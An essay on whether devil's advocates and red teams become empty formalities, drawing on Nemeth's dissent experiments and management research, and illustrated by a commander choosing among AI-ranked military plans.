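# Ritualized dissent: when devil's advocates and red teams become formalities

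## What assigned challenge is and what it is meant to do

Assigned challenge is the practice of giving a person or group the job of arguing against a plan before an organization adopts it. Armies, intelligence services, companies and banks use some version of it. The challenger need not believe the objection. A staff officer, for example, may think a plan excellent and still have orders to argue against it. *Assigned dissent*, which psychologists also call contrived dissent, is disagreement that a role or procedure requires. *Authentic dissent* comes from someone who holds the view and was not asked to argue it. Organizations use assigned dissent largely because they can schedule it for every meeting, which they cannot do with authentic dissent.

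### The office behind the name

The most familiar challenger is the devil's advocate, a person or unit instructed to argue against the favored option. The name comes from the Catholic Church. In 1587 Pope Sixtus V established the post of Promoter of the Faith, a canon lawyer whose duty was to oppose the making of a saint. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and holes in the evidence, and he argued that the reported miracles were frauds. People called him the devil's advocate, and they called the lawyer who argued for the candidate God's advocate. Church procedure required the Promoter's participation at the important steps, and the candidate's supporters had to answer his objections. Few people who play devil's advocate in meetings today have comparable powers.

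In 1983, Pope John Paul II reformed the office of devil's advocate and took away much of its power. He also canonized 482 people during his reign, far more than any earlier pope. The change to the office may well have contributed to the rise, but the totals can't show how much, because other things changed too. The same reforms let local bishops open investigations and replaced the courtroom contest with a historical study, and in those years the Vatican also lowered the number of miracles a candidate needed. John Paul II wanted more saints, from more countries, so the weaker office and the longer list may both be effects of one policy. The count is also slightly misleading, because nearly half of the 482 were Korean and Vietnamese martyrs whom he canonized in two ceremonies, in 1984 and 1988. All of them had reached beatification, the last stage before sainthood, by 1968, while the office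 still had its full powers.

### Agreement that comes too early

Outside the Church, the role is a remedy for groups that agree before they have looked properly at the alternatives. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis named this problem *groupthink*. It occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity more than a realistic appraisal. They keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for consent, and press anyone who objects to stop. Janis's best-known case was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. One of his remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate at every meeting held to weigh policy alternatives.

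Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and later experiments have supported only parts of his theory. The narrower problem does not depend on his theory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) includes authority and consensus among the pressures on judgment. People give way to those who hold power, and when they are unsure they look to what everyone else thinks. Neither pressure requires a close-knit group. The ministry points to the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, which found the planning "wholly inadequate", and argues that structured challenge could have produced a sounder analysis. That claim is made in hindsight and cannot be tested.

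An assigned challenger is meant to raise objections that nobody would otherwise have raised. The assignment also protects the challenger, since it is hard to accuse someone of disloyalty for doing an assigned job. The drawback is that everyone knows the challenger would have objected to whichever plan came first.

### A commander and three ranked plans

Suppose a brigade commander has to reopen a supply road through a valley. A planning system uses intelligence reports, the condition of the units and the terrain to produce three ranked courses of action (the military term for candidate plans). The first sends the main force up the road at night and relies on an allied unit to hold the pass behind it. The second takes a longer route around the valley. The third waits four days for air support. Before the commander chooses, a standing procedure requires one staff officer to argue against the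 first plan.

The three plans are *machine-presented options*, a short list that an AI system prepares for a human decision-maker. They change the situation Janis described. No colleague in the room wrote the first plan, so the officer can attack it without offending anyone, but has nobody to ask why it ranked first. And because the argument is limited to the list, a good case against the first plan will tend to push the commander toward the second, even if the best plan is one the system left out.

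*COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) introduced one such system. It gives a large language model excerpts of military doctrine and a commander's mission information, in text and images, and drafts courses of action within seconds for the commander to review, refine and approve. Goecks tested it in a militarized version of the video game StarCraft II. By July 2026 it was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. It remains an experimental testbed, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), and its developers still want to find out how such tools change the duties of planning staffs.

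The US military already fights with a related system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines intelligence feeds on one map and can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets for a given strike, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, about double the January figure. The Department of War announced newer tools that turn intelligence into options within seconds, and its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, gave an assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". How much that assurance means depends on whether a person can still persuade a commander to choose something that isn't on the system's list.

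AI-generated options may be good. In an Air Force experiment in the fall of 2025, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best AI tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid. Military personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action met that standard. The comparison favored the AI, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) shows, because the organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and the winning company had cleaned up all the data beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

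Even if the 97 percent figure is accurate, a challenger still has plenty to do. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that viability here means roughly whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The night march up the valley could stay within all these limits and still fail because the allied unit abandons the pass.

### Devil's advocates, counter-plans and red teams

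In the valley example, a devil's advocate would tell the commander that the allied unit may withdraw and that the column would then be cut off. The advocate does not have to propose an alternative. In *dialectical inquiry*, which the management scholar Richard Mason proposed in 1969, one side sets out the favored plan with its assumptions, and the other builds a complete counter-plan on the opposite assumptions. Here, the counter-plan would assume that the allies will leave within a day. The commander hears both and has to decide which account of the allies to believe. This takes more staff time than a critique, but it gives the commander an alternative if the favored plan is rejected.

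A *red team*, in the sense used here, is a group assigned to test what a plan takes for granted. In the valley example, it would examine the assumptions behind all three courses of action and might ask why there are only three. People often confuse the term with other uses, partly because of its history. In the war simulations of the 1960s, red stood for the Soviet Union, and the red team played the Soviet side. The Ministry of Defence calls a group that does this a *red cell*. Its members adopt the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or some other interested party. In the example, a red cell would play the enemy commander and try to stop the column. In computer security, a red team is a group that breaks into an organization's own networks, with permission, to find the weak points before a real intruder does. It would test the security of the planning system rather than the plan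 for the valley.

The difference matters because an organization can do plenty of one and none of the other. According to Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, playing the enemy in a wargame exposes weaknesses in how a plan would be carried out, while testing assumptions exposes flaws in how planners conceived it. If the wargame's designers also assume that the allied unit stays put, the night march can win every round without anyone testing that assumption. Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, reports that many American commands kept their red cells but gave up the standing teams that examined their own reasoning. The Army closed its red team school in 2021.

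Britain has also moved away from separate teams, but deliberately. The ministry's 2021 handbook replaced a guide to independent red teams with one that asks everyone to adopt a "red team mindset", on the grounds that formal teams require time and people that are often unavailable. The training may well make planners better at questioning their own work. But the commander then has no separate challenger, and it is hard to verify that planners who claim the mindset practice it.

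### When a challenge is only a ritual

A challenge is *ritualized* when people carry it out and record it but it has almost no chance of changing the decision. A good test is whether the decision would at least sometimes have been different without the challenge. Minutes and sign-off sheets cannot settle this, because a ritualized challenge produces the same paperwork as a real one.

"Differed" should include changes to a plan as well as outright rejection. If the commander keeps the first plan but posts a company of the brigade's own troops at the pass, the challenge has achieved its purpose.

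Assigned challenge should change decisions at least sometimes, but one decision proves little about whether it works. When the first plan is the best available, a good challenge should leave it unchanged. Suppose that three in every hundred first-ranked plans have a serious flaw. A perfect challenger would overturn only those three, so a record of 97 approvals would be no cause for concern. A challenger who overturned none would have an almost identical record of 100 approvals. Only the few cases in which the plan was flawed would show the difference between them.

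"Absent" has to mean that the whole procedure is gone, not just that the officer stayed silent. Planners who expect hard questions may fix a plan before anyone asks them, in which case the challenge has altered the decision even though the meeting changed nothing. This is the most respectable defense of a review that never seems to overturn anything, but it is easy to abuse because it can explain any record of zero changes.

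The test identifies challenges that have influence, but it doesn't measure whether that influence improves decisions. For example, an objection that frightens a commander away from a sound plan passes the test.

A challenge to a flawed plan can fail in three places: the challenger may not produce a strong objection, the objection may not reach the commander, or the commander may not give it enough weight to change course. Let *s*, *r* and *w* be the shares of cases that succeed at each step, counting only those that succeeded at the step before. The challenge then corrects a share *s* × *r* × *w* of the flawed plans. If each share is one half, it corrects one flawed plan in eight. The three should be considered separately because if any one is close to zero, improving the other two achieves next to nothing.

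An officer who has ten minutes, no access to the data behind the ranking and no real disagreement with the plan may raise a weak but safe objection, such as the weather. In the Air Force experiment, the people and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing material, and under pressure the people often forgot or misremembered it. An officer who argues about figures from memory will probably lose to a system that stores every figure. The officer has a better chance with something the briefing left out, but finding it takes time, and the pace of strikes makes that harder. Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That averages about one every four minutes, day and night, though the work was spread across many staffs.

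A commander may discount even a strong objection when everyone knows that the officer who raised it had to say something. Experiments at Berkeley suggest that an argument opens up listeners' thinking less when they know the speaker is playing a role.

An objection may also never reach the people making the decision. Gerber describes two cases from 2013. Central Command planned on the assumption that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions, and the planners acknowledged the alternatives. But they had no clear process for drafting a formal contingency plan without orders, they had no incentive to complicate their work, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to the commanders. The Afghan government fell to the Taliban in August 2021,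 and Assad held on until December 2024. Gerber was a member of the team and chose two challenges that later events supported, so we cannot infer from them how often the red team was right. We also cannot know whether the commanders would have planned differently had they seen the alternatives.

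## Why the same argument counts for less when it is assigned

At Central Command, the red team's alternatives never reached the commanders. Psychologists have studied a simpler situation, in which everyone hears the objection, to see how it affects their thinking. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments in which participants read the same objection, word for word. The experimenters changed only what participants knew about the person making it. The experiments built on earlier research into how outnumbered people influence a majority.

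### How a minority influences the people who outvote it

Majorities usually get their way. Nemeth told Schlitz in the interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 percent of the time. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici wanted to know how people with neither numbers nor authority sometimes persuade others anyway, and he thought they did it by refusing to give way.

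In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were accomplices. When the accomplices called every slide green, the four real participants did so 8.42 percent of the time, according to Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) in *Minority Influence*. A control group with no accomplices said "green" 0.25 percent of the time. When the accomplices called only two-thirds of the slides green, the real participants did so 1.25 percent of the time, too close to the control group to count as influence.

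The consistent pair therefore won a little open agreement, and they also affected how participants judged colors in private. When the experimenters later tested each participant alone with colors that changed gradually from blue to green, those who had sat with the consistent pair started calling the colors green earlier. In 1976 Moscovici and Lage ran the test with majorities as well. A consistent majority won open agreement on about 40 percent of answers, compared with 10 percent for a consistent minority, but only the consistent minority changed where participants privately drew the line between blue and green.

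Moscovici explained this with his conversion theory. People who disagree with a majority worry about being the odd one out, so they give in outwardly without thinking much about the question. They feel no such pressure when they disagree with a minority, but if the minority holds its position, they start to wonder whether it has noticed something and recheck the evidence.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, asked participants to report the afterimage, the complementary color people see briefly after a colored slide disappears. The reported afterimages moved toward red-purple, the complement of green, after a minority had called the blue slides green, but not after a majority had. When Doms and Van Avermaet repeated the experiment, they found the shift in both cases. Martin later found a likely reason, as Butera and colleagues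 recount. The strange answer made people look more carefully, whether it came from a majority or a minority, and they saw more green because the original blue slide contained a good deal of it. When Martin used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way.

Wood and colleagues' 1994 meta-analysis of such experiments supports a modest version of the theory. Minorities have more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, but majorities have private influence too.

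To be useful, a devil's advocate only has to make people look at a question again, even if nobody is persuaded. Nemeth developed this idea, arguing that people who face a dissenting majority concentrate on the majority's answer, while people who face a dissenting minority consider more possibilities, including some that nobody has mentioned.

In 1983, Nemeth and Wachtler used a visual puzzle to compare the influence of majorities and minorities. They showed people a standard figure and asked which of six other figures had it hidden inside. Three of them did. Accomplices in each group, either a majority of four or a minority of two, all picked one easy figure and one difficult one, and in some groups their difficult figure was wrong. Participants copied the majority more often than the minority, but those who faced the minority found more hidden figures that the accomplices hadn't named. They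 didn't pick more wrong figures of their own, so they weren't just guessing more freely. They did better whether or not the minority was right about the difficult figure.

Results like these underlie the claim in Nemeth's *Minority Influence Theory* (2010) that dissenters stimulate thought "even when they are wrong". In the valley example, an officer who wrongly predicts that the allied unit will abandon the pass might still lead the staff to recheck the map and notice a weak bridge. However, the 1983 result compares people who faced a minority with people who faced a majority. Part of the gap may come from majorities narrowing people's search, which would make the minority's own contribution smaller than it looks.

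All these dissenters seemed to mean what they said, so none of the experiments shows what happens when the group knows that someone told the dissenter to disagree.

### The injury award experiment

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them, as she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. She began the work in 1998 with three graduate students, and Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown published it in 2001 as *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*. Forty-seven women took part, sitting in fours around a partitioned table and communicating only by computer. Each group had to agree on how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The experimenters knew from a pretest that people would favor a low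 award for this case, and every participant started below $150,000.

The messages that appeared on each woman's screen came from a prepared script, although she believed that the others at the table had written them. On the first ballot she learned that two of the others agreed with her. The third, person B, depended on the condition:

- With no dissent, B also favored a low award.
- With authentic dissent, B argued for a high award and appeared to believe in it.
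- With a devil's advocate, B made the same arguments for a high award, but the participants knew that the experimenter had asked B to play the part. They did not know what B really thought.

In real meetings, people who believe an objection may argue it better and for longer than people who don't, and then a study can't tell whether listeners respond to the belief or to the better argument. The script removes this problem because the argument was always made and was always equally strong. Of the three shares *s*, *r* and *w*, the experimenters held the first two constant, so any difference had to come from how people received the objection.

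After the discussion, each woman listed her thoughts about the case. Coders separated her own thoughts from paraphrases of the case or of somebody else's comment, and noted whether the thoughts favored her position or considered both sides. Women who had faced authentic dissent had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to the two sides. Women who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the low award they had favored from the start.

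Nemeth and her colleagues call this last reaction *cognitive bolstering*. People who bolster answer a challenge by thinking of more reasons for the view they already held. A juror might read that the victim will be in pain for years and respond by thinking of reasons why juries are too generous. This can look like careful deliberation because the juror is thinking hard about the case.

The experimenters also measured whether the women changed their minds about the award. Chance could easily have produced the difference they found between authentic dissent and the devil's advocate. Opinion change is the measure closest to a decision, so it would matter most to the brigade commander.

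### What the popular version leaves out

The finding spread quickly. When Nemeth presented it at a conference in Berkeley, the Harvard Business School professor Dorothy Leonard said she had been recommending devil's advocates to executives for years. According to Nemeth, Leonard promptly changed her teaching and books. Popular accounts have since overstated the finding.

Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* reports that Nemeth's work indicates the advocate "isn't as persuasive" as a true dissident, but that difference did not show up reliably in the award experiment. The newsletter post *conviction by proxy* warns that staged dissent "may do harm", because a group that knows the objection is staged looks for reasons why its original view was right. To show harm, groups with an advocate would have to do worse than groups with no dissent, and the two did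 not differ reliably in the experiment.

Nemeth's own retelling in Spirituality & Health invites the same misreading. She writes that the devil's advocate "appears to do the reverse" of what its supporters intend, but she bases this on a comparison with authentic dissent, which isn't enough to show it. Suppose that people who meet no dissent list five thoughts in favor of their own view, people who meet an advocate also list five, and people who meet a real dissenter list three. The advocate's listeners have more self-supporting thoughts than the real dissenter's listeners, but only because the real dissenter reduced the number. To tell whether a devil's advocate makes people dig in or just has no effect on them, we have to compare the advocate's listeners with people who meet no dissent, and the experiment found no reliable difference between those two groups.

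Varol (2018) does mention how little the advocate differed from no dissent, and concludes that the technique doesn't work. This is closer to the results but still too strong, because the experiment was small. With 47 women in three conditions, each condition had about 16 if the groups were of similar size. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √(2/16), or about 0.35 standard deviations, so a difference has to reach roughly 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With an effect that large, the average person in the better group would outscore about three-quarters of the other group. If a devil's advocate improved people's thinking by half a standard deviation, which would be a worthwhile gain, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

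Likewise, the experiment didn't show that real dissenters change people's opinions more than devil's advocates do, but it was too small to show that the two are equally persuasive.

### An advocate who believes the objection

A supporter of devil's advocates could object that the participants didn't know what person B really thought, and that people might listen to an advocate they knew to be sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*.

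Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member of each group was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every condition. In one condition, she acted as an authentic dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate. In one of these, the group knew nothing about her real opinion; in another, they knew she agreed with the majority; and in the third, they knew she believed what she was arguing.

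After the discussion, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and coders scored their number and quality. People who had faced the authentic dissenter did better than those who had faced any of the three advocates. Results did not differ among the three kinds of advocate on any measure. Nemeth says this surprised almost everyone, because people expected it to matter whether the advocate believed the argument.

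The most informative comparison is between the authentic dissenter and the advocate who believed her own argument. Both had held the view from the beginning, the group knew this, and both typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue it. Insincerity therefore can't fully explain the advocate's weakness.

If the result holds outside the laboratory, appointing a sincere dissenter as the official challenger may make her less persuasive. Suppose one of the brigade's staff officers has been saying for a week that the allied unit will leave. She knows the case against the night march and believes it, but once the commander assigns her to argue it, the rest of the staff may start treating her warning as part of the procedure. The commander might do better to let her give her own view and assign the formal role to somebody else.

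Unlike the award experiment, the management experiment included a dissenter in all four conditions that Nemeth describes, so its results cannot show whether any of the advocates was better than having no dissenter. The experimenters also counted how many good ideas people had after the discussion, which is a reasonable sign of broader thinking. They did not test whether people chose better, which matters to a commander who has to pick one plan.

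### Why an assignment might weaken an argument

Some discounting of assigned objections is perfectly rational. An objection gives listeners an argument, and the fact that someone objected is also a piece of evidence. Take the earlier assumption that three in every hundred first-ranked plans have a serious flaw. Suppose that a competent officer who is free to stay silent objects to 60 percent of flawed plans and 10 percent of sound ones. If she objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises from 3 percent to about 16 percent, before anyone has considered her reasons:

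(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

An officer ordered to object would have objected anyway, so the fact that the officer objected leaves the chance at 3 percent. The commander should then judge the plan on the officer's reasons alone.

This can explain why people discount an advocate whose opinion they don't know, but it explains less well why they discount one who sincerely holds the view. If the staff know that she reached her view before anyone gave her the role, her belief is as good a warning as it was before, and the chance should go back up to 16 percent. In the management experiment, people who faced such an advocate still produced fewer and poorer solutions than people who faced an authentic dissenter. Producing solutions is different from estimating probabilities, so the result doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. But it does suggest that the assignment removes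 something besides information about what the speaker believes.

Nemeth thinks an assigned argument counts for less partly because making it takes less courage. Someone who openly disagrees with everyone else takes a risk, so listeners may infer that they hold the view strongly. An assigned advocate avoids most of that risk. *No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006) tested the courage explanation directly. Participants read a jury transcript in which four jurors argued for conviction and two for acquittal. The two were more persuasive when the transcript showed them being harassed for their position, which fits the idea that people respect dissent more when the dissenter suffers for it.

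Baron's other results fit Nemeth's account less well. In some cases harassment helped the minority only when its arguments were weak. If courage made people examine arguments more carefully, weak arguments should have become less persuasive. Readers seem instead to have taken the minority's courage as a reason to believe them, without looking too closely at what they said. Baron also did not confirm that minorities provoke more careful thinking than majorities do. So courage may well make dissenters more persuasive without producing the broader thinking that Nemeth found.

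It is also unclear how much courage participants could see in the Berkeley experiments. The dissenter was a stranger typing behind a partition, with no job or friendships at stake. Either very slight signs of courage are enough to produce the effect, or something else caused it.

Another possible reason is that the group can't persuade an advocate. As Nemeth told Schlitz, "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Groups usually direct more of their discussion at a dissenter, mainly in the hope of restoring agreement, and it's easier to change someone's mind if you understand why they think as they do. Trying to persuade a dissenter may therefore lead people to consider both sides. There is no point in trying to persuade an advocate, because the role requires the advocate to keep objecting whatever anyone replies.

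Listeners may also attribute the objection to the role and not consider it further. When people hear a view that conflicts with their own, they look for the cause, and if they find one unrelated to the subject, they can keep their own view unchanged. In an experiment Mugny published in 1984, a minority disagreed with participants on a line-judging task. Normally the minority had a hidden influence on their later judgments. When Mugny told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority lost all its influence, open and hidden, presumably because people assumed it had fallen for an illusion. Butera and colleagues conclude that a minority has influence only if people think it might be right. An assignment could work the same way, by offering an explanation for the disagreement that has nothing to do with the merits of the plan.

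This would also explain the case of the sincere advocate. Her listeners knew that she believed the objection, but they could still attribute her persistence to the instructions. When the authentic dissenter repeated her case for eight rounds, the only obvious explanation was that the replies hadn't convinced her.

The Berkeley design cannot separate these explanations. An advocate who believes the assigned view shows little courage, has to keep arguing, and can have what she says attributed to her assignment. All three explanations predict that she will do worse than an authentic dissenter, and she did. Experimenters would need conditions that change one thing at a time. They could tell the group that the advocate will stop as soon as someone convinces her, which would give people a reason to argue with her. Or they could have a real dissenter object anonymously, which would remove the assigned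 role but still require little courage.

A related experiment suggests that asking people to criticize doesn't always spoil the criticism. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues asked 52 groups of five women in the United States for ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Some groups were given the usual brainstorming rule against criticism, others were told to debate and even criticize each other's ideas, and the rest received no special instruction. The groups told to debate produced reliably more ideas than those without an instruction. They didn't reliably beat the brainstorming groups, so some of the benefit may come from any encouragement to produce many ideas. Still, the request for criticism did no visible damage. The experimenters made it to everyone and didn't assign sides, so people could object to the ideas they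 actually disliked.

Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned challenge. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm where people who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and answer questions about them. She called this "like a clone of authentic dissent". The people who favor the purchase have to build the case against it themselves, so they can't dismiss it as somebody else's role. The exercise also takes far more work than ten minutes of objections in a meeting. The idea is appealing, but she describes only one firm's practice and offers no comparison to show that the memos improve its investments.

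### How much weight the experiments can bear

The two experiments isolate a cause better than they measure the size of its effect. Because the dissenters followed a script, the difference between authentic and assigned dissent came from what the listeners believed about them. But the script also meant that neither experiment contained authentic dissent in the strict sense, only messages that participants took for real opinions. Real dissenters may know more about the problem and refuse to let it drop, or they may irritate everyone so much that nobody listens. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how large the gap would be in a headquarters.

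Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If a difference has to reach 0.7 standard deviations to count as reliable, then every reliable difference in the award experiment was at least about that large, even if the true one is smaller. This problem is common in psychology. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that it could reproduce the original effect in only 39, with effects about half as large on average. This is a good reason to expect the true gap between authentic and assigned dissent to be smaller than the published one, though it doesn't make the Berkeley results false.

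Participants in the management experiment may also have influenced one another. In the award experiment, each woman saw only scripted messages, so the participants could not affect one another and each counted as a separate case. Nemeth's description of the management experiment mentions a script only for the dissenter. If the other three members wrote their own comments, one talkative person could have raised or lowered the number of ideas the whole group had. The number of groups would then matter more than the number of people, and differences among the three kinds of advocate would be harder to detect. A sincere advocate might therefore be somewhat better than an insincere one without the experiment showing it.

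No direct replication of either experiment seems to exist. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, again hold that dissent should be authentic if it is to stimulate divergent thinking, but repeating a conclusion does not add evidence for it. Other researchers have compared the two kinds of dissent differently. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, for example, formed three-person groups whose members really agreed or disagreed about where to invest money, and gave some of the groups a devil's advocate as well. The researchers do not control what is said in groups like these, so real dissenters can argue better or worse than devil's advocates do.

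## Assigned dissent compared with none and with real disagreement

The Berkeley experiments mainly compared devil's advocates with people who seemed to mean their objections. In organizations, though, everyone discussing a plan often likes it, so the only alternative to an assigned challenger is no challenger. Management researchers have been comparing those two situations since the 1970s, and their results are more favorable to devil's advocates.

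### What an advocate adds when nobody objects

Many researchers compared devil's advocacy with what they called the expert approach, which represented ordinary decision-making. Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, describes this as the traditional method, in which staff experts analyze the problem and make a recommendation that decision-makers work from. In the experiments, some participants received only the experts' recommendation. Others also received a devil's advocate's critique of it or a counter-plan, as dialectical inquiry requires.

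Schwenk combined the results of these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. The brigade commander's situation is similar. A planning system's ranked list takes the place of the staff experts' proposal, and without the challenge procedure the commander would just read the list and choose.

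The comparison has some weaknesses. Someone who reads a critique has also read more analysis, so part of the benefit may come from the extra information rather than the opposition. Much of the early research also relied on one narrow task, in which participants repeatedly predicted a number from several imperfect indicators. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of the material affected the results, and they questioned how earlier researchers had set up the two methods. Many participants also worked alone with a written critique, without a meeting or a colleague they might resent.

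In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that talked until they reached a consensus. Both methods of structured challenge led to better recommendations and assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were more willing to keep working together.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same with fast-rising middle managers. Those who had used a challenge procedure made better decisions and said they had reconsidered more of their assumptions, but they accepted the outcome less. That could be a serious drawback, because the people in the meeting often have to carry out the plan. It could also be a sign that the procedure worked, since staff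 who have just heard the case against the night march should be less enthusiastic about it than staff who haven't.

As the managers gained experience, their decisions and reactions improved and they needed less time. This happened with all three approaches, including consensus, so at least part of the gain probably came from knowing the task and each other better.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether a devil's advocate or a full counter-plan works better, and their results conflict. Groups with a counter-plan produced better assumptions in a 1986 study, but a 1989 study found neither method better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found the reverse of the 1986 result. The groups with an advocate produced better assumptions, but they took longer to produce a plan. Valacich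 and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with an advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups that used a counter-plan or an expert's proposal.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason proposed dialectical inquiry. The experiments favor the devil's advocate, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experimenters mostly used students, while the field researchers worked with practicing managers, who may know enough about their business to build a serious counter-plan. But a case study usually can't show what the managers would have decided without the procedure. Whether a group uses either method probably matters more than which one it uses.

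A 2004 law requires American intelligence analysts to use structured techniques of this kind. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on twelve such techniques, includes a systematic review that rates the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. In a survey for the same dissertation, about a third of 80 analysts at one agency said they never used the techniques.

### Groups whose members really disagree

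*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment on both assigned and real disagreement. The researchers recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations and asked each which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three in which either all members preferred the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used the devil's advocate technique, so the researchers could measure the effect of each type of dissent with and without the other.

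The study measured how one-sidedly the groups looked for information. Groups that favor an option tend to seek out material that supports it, so further research barely tests their choice. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and confidence explained much of the effect. If one of three colleagues has reached a different conclusion about the same problem, the other two have some reason to doubt their own. A devil's advocate gives them no such reason, because they know that everyone agreed before the role was assigned.

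The two kinds of dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer and colleagues used a similar design in 2009 to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a failing project. Over several rounds of investment, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, perhaps because a formal slot for objections makes it easier for the real dissenter to speak up. The brigade officer who doubts the allied unit may say so more readily if someone else has already had to criticize the plan.

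Less escalation doesn't always mean a better decision, though, because some losing projects are worth finishing and abandoning them also wastes money. To test whether dissent improves a group's decisions, researchers need a problem with a right answer.

### Hidden profiles

In a *hidden profile*, the group as a whole has enough information to identify the best option, but no single member does. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such problem in 1985, and psychologists have built others since. Suppose the logistics officer knows that a bridge on the valley road is weak, the intelligence officer knows that the allied commander is negotiating with the enemy, and the air officer knows that aircraft will be free in two days instead of four. Each officer still thinks the night march looks best. If they put the three facts together, they will see that they should wait for the aircraft.

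Groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best option, compared with 18 percent when they divided it among the members. Groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows, partly because any member can bring it up, whereas a fact that only one person knows gets discussed only if that person raises it. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they initially preferred.

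*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested how much real disagreement helps groups make decisions. Groups of three students had to choose a long-distance airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten good or bad points. Candidate C was clearly the best, but the experimenters divided the points so that each student saw a misleading sample, a setup called a hidden profile.

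| Candidate | What the group knows in total | What each member knows |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

For example, all three students knew the same four strengths of candidate A, but each knew a different two of A's six weaknesses. In trials beforehand, 87 percent of people who saw all the information chose C, compared with only 11 percent of those who saw one member's share.

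The students studied their sheets, privately named their favorite and then handed everything back. The experimenters then used these choices to put together groups that agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that its members held different information. The analysis covered 135 groups, 19 of which had all the information from the start and chose C every time. The other 116 did much worse:

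- When all three members favored the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose C (7 percent).
- When members disagreed but nobody favored C, 12 of 46 groups chose C (26 percent).
- When members disagreed and one of them favored C, 26 of 42 groups chose C (62 percent).

Twelve groups chose a candidate whom none of their members had initially preferred. This second result is remarkable because standard models of group choice, which predict a decision from members' initial preferences, do not allow for it. The result fits Nemeth's view that dissenters can help even when they are wrong.

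However, it is also the weaker result. A group choosing at random would pick C 25 percent of the time, so disagreement among people who were all wrong only brought groups up to about chance. The difference between 7 and 26 percent is barely significant (*p* = 0.044), and it would not have been significant if just one more of the 28 like-minded groups had found C (*p* would be about 0.11). The increase from 26 to 62 percent is much more secure. Dissent apparently helps most when the dissenter is right, and no procedure can guarantee that.

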